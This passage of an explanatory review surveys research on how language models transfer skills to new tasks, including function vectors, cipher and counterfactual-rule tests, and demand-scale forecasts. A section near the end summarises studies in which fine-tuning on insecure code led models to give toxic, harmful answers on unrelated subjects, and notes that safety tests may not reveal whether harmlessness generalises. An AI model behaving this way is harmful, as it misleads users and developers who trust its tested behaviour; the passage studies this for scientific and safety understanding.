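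But these vectors came mostly from different attention heads. The 20 strongest heads for instructions and the 20 strongest for examples had only seven in common in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and four in those with 8 billion. Two random sets of 20 from the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average, so the overlap is small but well above chance. The effects of instructions were also weaker than those of examples and more spread out over the heads.

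Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which might mean they carry different information. Some of the benefit came from adding a larger vector overall, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models.

Instruction tuning made a large difference. In the OLMo 2 models, vectors from examples worked at every stage of training, but vectors from instructions improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning, added little. In three base models, a vector taken from the tuned version raised accuracy almost to the tuned version's level, though it helped little or not at all in the Llama 3.2 models. This fits Hewitt's finding that base models can already do much of what tuning brings out. The three models could carry out the task once the vector had selected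 it, so part of what they lacked was a reliable way to identify the task from the instruction.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more in common between instructions and examples. They looked for attention heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task. For capital cities, one head produces "cities" and "towns", and for opposites, another produces "opposite" and "reverse". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

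The two results are compatible because the researchers selected heads by different rules. Davidson and colleagues took the 20 heads with the strongest effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues counted any head that had a suitable word among its ten most probable in at least 10% of the prompts. A head could easily meet that standard without being among the 20 most influential. The heads that met it still affect behaviour. Copying their outputs into bare prompts restored between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, while outputs from a related task did not.

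The shared heads may also explain why rewording an instruction can matter so much. For the same set of opposites, accuracy varied fourfold between prompts. The heads were more active in prompts that led to correct answers, and amplifying them corrected some of the failures. In one failure, the model had to name the maker of the "Bluesmobile", a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, and gave the film's title instead of "Dodge". Yang and colleagues suggest that the signal for the task was too weak to overcome ordinary word association. This resembles the example above, where a third of the probability went to storytelling, although nobody has shown that the strength of these heads corresponds to a probability.

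Few-shot results are weak evidence of how well a model can work out a task from instructions. The same model may be able to do a task but fail to recognize it when the prompt describes it in words, so a failure with one wording doesn't show that the ability is absent.

### Recognising the task without reaching the fact

Even a model that identifies the task correctly may not be able to use what it knows. In the hidden-task formula, this problem falls under the other factor, p(output | task, prompt). *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* followed 230 facts through the training of two OLMo 3 models, testing each fact in six question formats. If a model had a single store of facts and could retrieve a fact in one format, it should also be able to retrieve it in any other format it had learned to handle. For example, if such a model can complete "The capital of France is" and has learned to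 answer multiple-choice questions, it should also be able to answer a multiple-choice question about the capital of France.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, 1,031 cases could test this prediction, and in 47.9% of them the fact was not available in the second format by the expected point in training. The figure for the 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%. These percentages are hard to interpret alone because the researchers considered a model competent in a format once it could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts. A fact might be missing only because it was harder than most and the model was still weak in that format.

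A statistical test in the same study deals with this objection. At every point in training, it rejected the explanation that the results came only from some facts being harder than others and some formats being harder than others. By the end of training, particular combinations of fact and format explained 23% of the variation in the 7-billion-parameter model's results.

The researchers also searched four models for parts tied to one fact in one format. In tests on countries' official languages, disabling these parts in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model cut accuracy on the target question by 29% to 89%. Accuracy changed by no more than 8% for the same fact in other formats or for other facts in the same format. The search procedure rewarded this selectivity, so the result shows that such parts exist but doesn't rule out that the model also stores something shared between formats.

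Facts that a model first learned to produce in its own words generally became available in other formats, but facts first learned in other formats carried over less well to answers in its own words. Success on a multiple-choice test therefore predicts success on open questions poorly. Writing out the reasoning before answering reduced this problem and largely made up for the disabled parts of the model, apparently by drawing on parts tied to other formats. A model that reasons first may therefore transfer better between formats than one that must answer at once.

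### A theory of zero-shot prediction

In *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, Mehta and Harchaoui (2025) analyze mathematically when zero-shot prediction can match ordinary supervised learning. They study image classification with models like OpenAI's CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions. To classify a new picture without labelled examples, the user writes a description of each class, such as "photo of a cat", and the model picks the class whose description best matches the picture.

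With labelled pictures, one could learn the link from image to label directly. The zero-shot method has to go through text. For a finite set of captions and a single label, the theory's indirect predictor amounts to

p(label | image) = Σ p(label | caption) · p(caption | image).

The user's descriptions supply the first factor, and pretraining supplies the second. Suppose that a picture matches a caption about a tabby with probability 0.7 and one about a puppy with probability 0.3. Suppose also that the descriptions link the tabby caption to the label "cat" with probability 0.9 and the puppy caption to it with probability 0.1. The predictor then gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

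Mehta and Harchaoui prove that three quantities control how far this method falls short of the best direct predictor. Prompt bias measures how badly the user's descriptions fit the pretraining data and the test. Residual dependence measures how much information about the label is in the image but not in the caption. Estimation error comes from the limited number of training pairs and descriptions.

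The direct and indirect predictors are identical if the caption contains everything in the image that is relevant to the label, and if the pretraining data and the descriptions match the true relationships between images, captions and labels. The first condition often fails. If the captions are only "bird on a branch", a model that learns from them cannot identify the species, even if it is obvious in the picture. More pairs of the same kind would reduce the estimation error but would not add the missing information.

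The proof of the three-part split is general, but the detailed error bounds cover particular statistical methods based on kernels, a classical way of measuring similarity, and not the neural networks in CLIP. Mehta and Harchaoui also tested the first two quantities on simulated data and images.

A chatbot, by contrast, has no fixed list of labels. It writes its answers and has to work out from the instruction what kind of answer is wanted. Mehta and Harchaoui note that "prompting" means something else for language models. Their theory also relies on captions that the model sees during training, whereas the tasks in a language model's training text are not labelled. To apply the theory to a chatbot, one would first have to find something observable that connects the prompt to the answer, as a caption connects a picture to its class.

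## How well the explanations predict new cases

Researchers often explain a model's successes and failures only after seeing them, as GPT-3's developers did with some of its low scores. A stricter test of an explanation is to use it to predict which new tasks a model will do well and which it will fail. Forecasts based on how common a task and its answer are in ordinary text have at least partly passed this test, as have forecasts based on ratings of what each question requires.

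### Forecasts from probability

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived three predictions from the fact that language models learn by predicting internet text. A model should do better on tasks that are common in such text, on questions whose correct answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser degree, on questions whose input is probable. They expected this even for tasks with a fixed procedure, where the correct answer doesn't depend on how probable the text is.

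The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". A person who can decode a shift of 3 can also decode a shift of 2, but GPT-4 decoded 76% of messages with a shift of 3 and only 2% with a shift of 2. The most common shifts on the web are 1, 3 and 13. Writers use 1 as the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts and under 3% with each of the other 22. The prompts stated the shift and included one encoded sentence as an example, so these are few-shot results.

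Other pairs of tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse order | 32% |
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin | 39% | Do the same with an invented word ending | 13% |

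Sorting numbers is a useful control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. The theory therefore predicts little difference between the two ways of sorting numbers, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them.

The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

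p(input | output) · p(output).

Only one message fits a given piece of cipher text, so the first factor should settle the matter. But a model that decodes imperfectly will leave some probability on wrong messages. Suppose it gives a likelihood of 0.9 to the right word and 0.1 to a wrong word that is 20 times as probable in that sentence. The right word then has a probability of only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 20) ≈ 0.31.

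With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences but only 13% of sentences with unlikely words in a scrambled order. Its wrong answers could be fluent sentences. With a shift of 12, for example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

These are real forecasts, since they follow from the training objective and could have turned out wrong. However, they predict only which of two tasks will be harder, not how large the gap will be. Making them also requires knowing how often a task occurs in the training data. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web collection that McCoy and colleagues searched, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

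### The same test on a reasoning model

A model trained more on reasoning might not show these effects. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had almost no trouble with most of the rare tasks. For example, it joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters.

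Scores this high leave no room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was much better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12, but only when the hidden sentence was improbable. The probability of the answer still mattered a lot, with accuracy on one cipher test ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

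o1-preview nearly always joined letters correctly, whether they were first letters or second letters, but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens for second letters. Token counts may therefore be a better test of the theory than accuracy for stronger models, which make few mistakes on tasks this simple.

### Changing one rule of a familiar task

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer by changing the rules of 11 tasks that models could already do. Templates like those of GSM-Symbolic put new numbers into a question, but the arithmetic task here kept the same numbers and changed the answer. In base 9, 27 + 15 is 43, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. Other tasks used a version of Python that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0, a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped, and a guitar with retuned strings. If a model has learned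 addition in general, it should add about as well in base 9 as in base 10.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 zero-shot. A model might fail simply because it had not understood the new rule, so they also asked an easier question that depended on that rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (20 follows 18). GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

All four models did consistently worse under the altered rules, and in arithmetic some fell from nearly perfect scores to nearly zero. On most tasks, though, they still beat guessing. Models that did well on the ordinary version of a task also tended to do well on the altered one, so an ordinary benchmark score helps predict performance on unfamiliar versions. Adding up to 16 worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap between GPT-4's ordinary and altered arithmetic scores but did not close it.

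As McCoy's theory would predict, the models did better under altered rules that are fairly common. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. In the guitar task, GPT-4 did best with a popular alternative tuning.

### A narrow skill or a harder task?

Wu and colleagues take the drops as evidence that the models rely partly on procedures that work only under the usual rules. But an altered task may also be harder in itself. The researchers acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. Similarly, a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may need an extra step, first recalling it in the usual key and then converting it.

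The best evidence of a narrow skill comes from cases where the rarer task is no harder, so difficulty alone cannot explain why the models do worse on it. The models did better on the more common shift of 3 than on a shift of 2, which requires less counting. They also did better in base 16, which is more common than base 11 but has six extra digits instead of one.

In other cases, a model may lack a supporting skill that the altered task needs. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) examines letter puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet. Critics of Webb and colleagues' earlier work had found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly on these puzzles, and concluded that the models could solve only analogies similar to their training data. Webb and colleagues suspected that the problem was counting, since a solver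 has to find each letter's position in the new alphabet. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people.

This supports their explanation, but the two versions differed in more than the ability to count. They told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code normally wrote out its reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. Letting both versions reason, and giving only one of them the letters' positions, would separate the two effects.

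Later models also do poorly on related tests. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave contrary-to-fact rules to two models trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The models' written reasoning suggested that they were relying on memorised facts instead.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. It also gave them the same problems in five obscure languages, with full documentation in the prompt. The highest score was 11.2%, from a model that had up to five attempts and saw the error messages after each. Adding three solved examples to the prompt hardly helped.

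Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to unfamiliarity, because the code-sharing site GitHub has at least 340 times as many projects in Python as in any of these languages. But their inventors also made the languages awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Among these languages, the number of projects predicts the scores poorly. The best score was 11.2% in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, and 6.2% in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. No model solved a single problem in Whitespace, which has 125 projects. The experiment shows that skill in Python does not carry over easily, but not how much of the failure comes from a lack of training data.

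A model may score lower on an altered version of a task because its skill is narrow or because the altered version is harder. An evaluator can check this by giving both versions to people who know neither, with plenty of time. If people also find the altered version much harder, the model's lower score is weak evidence of a narrow skill. The evaluator can avoid using human testers by comparing the model's scores on two altered versions of similar difficulty, one common and one rare.

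### Rating what a question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast success on individual questions by measuring their difficulty. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two rate how long a question takes and how unlikely it is to have appeared elsewhere, the latter to account for possible contamination. A separate score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

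GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which the researchers divided into 63 tasks. Five people rated a sample, and their agreed ratings were close to GPT-4o's.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers took questions on which no other demand was higher and fitted a curve of the form

p(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))).

Here d is the level of demand, k sets how steeply success falls, and a is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1, it would get about 79% of level-3 questions and 33% of level-5 questions right. Unlike an average score, the ability should stay about the same if someone adds many hard questions to the test.

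A simple forecast compares the two profiles. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. For their main test, Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees. They trained one forest for each of 15 models, using the questions' ratings and a record of which questions the model got right.

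They measured how well the forecasts separated successes from failures with AUROC, another name for the AUC used in membership inference (0.5 for guessing). They compared the scales with two other methods, a Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict success from a question's text and a random forest that used word embeddings. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models:

| Questions to forecast | Demand scales | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
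|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The scales predict no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but better on new ones. Their forecasts were also well calibrated, with predicted and actual success rates differing by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Someone could therefore use the scales to forecast a model's overall score on a new benchmark fairly well, even though the forecasts for single questions would often be wrong.

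Prediction accuracy fell most for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it dropped only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, which they could fix by adding more. Until they do, the method is likely to be less reliable for the strongest models.

The benchmarks were new to the forecasting method, but they consisted of the kind of written questions researchers usually set. The results therefore don't show how well the scales would predict success at a different kind of task, such as an unfamiliar interactive game.

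Zhou and colleagues say that the scales allow causal explanation, which goes further than their evidence. Saying that a model failed because the demand exceeded its ability partly restates the result, since the ability is estimated from earlier successes and failures. Several demands also tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. Rewriting questions to raise one demand while keeping the others fixed would test the causal claim directly.

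### Emergent misalignment

These forecasts all concern whether a model can do a task, but training can also change how a model behaves in situations that seem unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on answers containing computer code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as one would expect, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

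In one control, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce this effect, so further training on code is not enough to cause it. In another, fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational did not produce it either, so the apparent reason for writing the flawed code must matter as well as the flaws themselves.

The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of safety alignment. To account for the educational control, this explanation must include a reason why the same kind of code erodes alignment in one setting and not in the other. The hidden-task formula suggests a possible answer. Someone who supplies flawed code without a warning is more likely to be careless or malicious than someone who supplies it for a lesson. Fine-tuning may raise the probability of that kind of author, who would also give bad answers on other subjects. This explanation fits the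 controls, but it was made after the fact. It would deserve more confidence if it correctly predicted which other training data also lead to bad answers on other subjects.

Cases like this make opaque generalisation a safety problem as well as a scientific one. A user who checks a model's sums in base 9 will notice when they are wrong. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on code will test its code, and may never ask the unrelated questions on which its behaviour has changed. Without a way to predict how far the effects of training will spread, nobody can say which tests would be enough. The demand scales don't help here because they rate only what a question requires, but Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for what a model is inclined to do.

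### Two rules that fit the same test

More testing helps only if it distinguishes between the rules a model might have learned. Suppose every message in a cipher test has a shift of 13, and each prompt states the shift. A model that moves each letter back by the stated number would give the same answers as one that ignores the number and always moves each letter back 13 places.

| Encoded word | Stated shift | Rule A | Rule B |
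|---|---|---|---|
| png | 13 | cat | cat |
| qbt | 13 | dog | dog |
| ecv | 2 | cat | rpi |

Both models get full marks on the test, however many messages it contains, but they differ on the first message with another shift. The evidence fits more than one hypothesis, which philosophers call underdetermination. Adding messages with a shift of 2 would eliminate rule B, but not a rule that works only for shifts of 2 and 13. GPT-4 followed neither A nor B, since it could decode shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but hardly any others.

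A test question can also fit more than one rule. In Webb and colleagues' shuffled alphabet, the first five letters are x, y, l, k, w. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", the intended rule is to replace the last letter with the one after it, but replacing the last letter with "w" fits the example equally well. On these puzzles, 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, as did 39% of people's errors in another study. Scoring these answers as wrong makes it look as though the solver found no rule.

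Evidence from outside the test can make some rules more plausible than others. If shifts of 13 are common in the training data and other shifts are rare, rule B becomes a serious possibility. Studying activations, as researchers do with function vectors, might show whether the stated number affects the model's answer.

The same reasoning applies to safety tests. When a model answers every test question harmlessly, we can't tell from the results alone whether it has learned to avoid harm in general or only in conversations that resemble the test.

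### Retrieval or reusable procedures

Researchers disagree about what kind of rule models usually learn. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that apparent transfer is mostly retrieval, in which the model finds text similar to the prompt in what it has learned and blends it into an answer. Others think models learn procedures that they can apply to new material.

GPT-4 does better on common ciphers than on rare ones, and GPT-J multiplies common numbers more accurately than rare ones. This suggests retrieval, because a general procedure would also work in rare cases. The studies of procedural documents support the view that models use general procedures, and so does the better-than-chance performance of most models under Wu's altered rules.

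Some evidence fits both explanations. Wu and colleagues found that as numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, which they took as a sign of memorisation. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and a model is very unlikely to have seen most of their sums. A procedure learned from many examples in base 10 and very few in base 9 would produce the same pattern.

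The two views are hard to tell apart unless their supporters say what each rules out. If blending includes taking a method from one text and applying it to numbers from another, it is much like using a procedure. To predict new cases, supporters of retrieval would have to define similarity before the test and predict that success will fall as similarity does. Supporters of procedures would have to name the procedure and predict success wherever it applies, including in rare cases. Wu and colleagues think that reasoning and reciting can coexist, to different degrees in different tasks, and the mixed results support this view.

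Others may reply that the dispute matters little in practice, because developers can train models on most useful tasks. EsoLang-Bench lends this some support. Sharma and Chopra chose languages that no company has a commercial reason to train on, so few customers will be affected when models fail at them.

This reply is reasonable for common tasks, but accepting it means giving up the claim that success on them is zero-shot transfer. It also works only if developers know in advance which tasks people will need. A company's staff may rely heavily on an in-house programming language that appears nowhere in public text. How well a model handles such a language could depend on how closely the language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment with Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%, but examples helped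 little in their own five languages.

Adding useful tasks to the training data also does not prevent unwanted generalisation. Training models on insecure code changed how they answered questions on other subjects, so a developer who adds a new task for good reasons still needs to know what else the model will learn from it.
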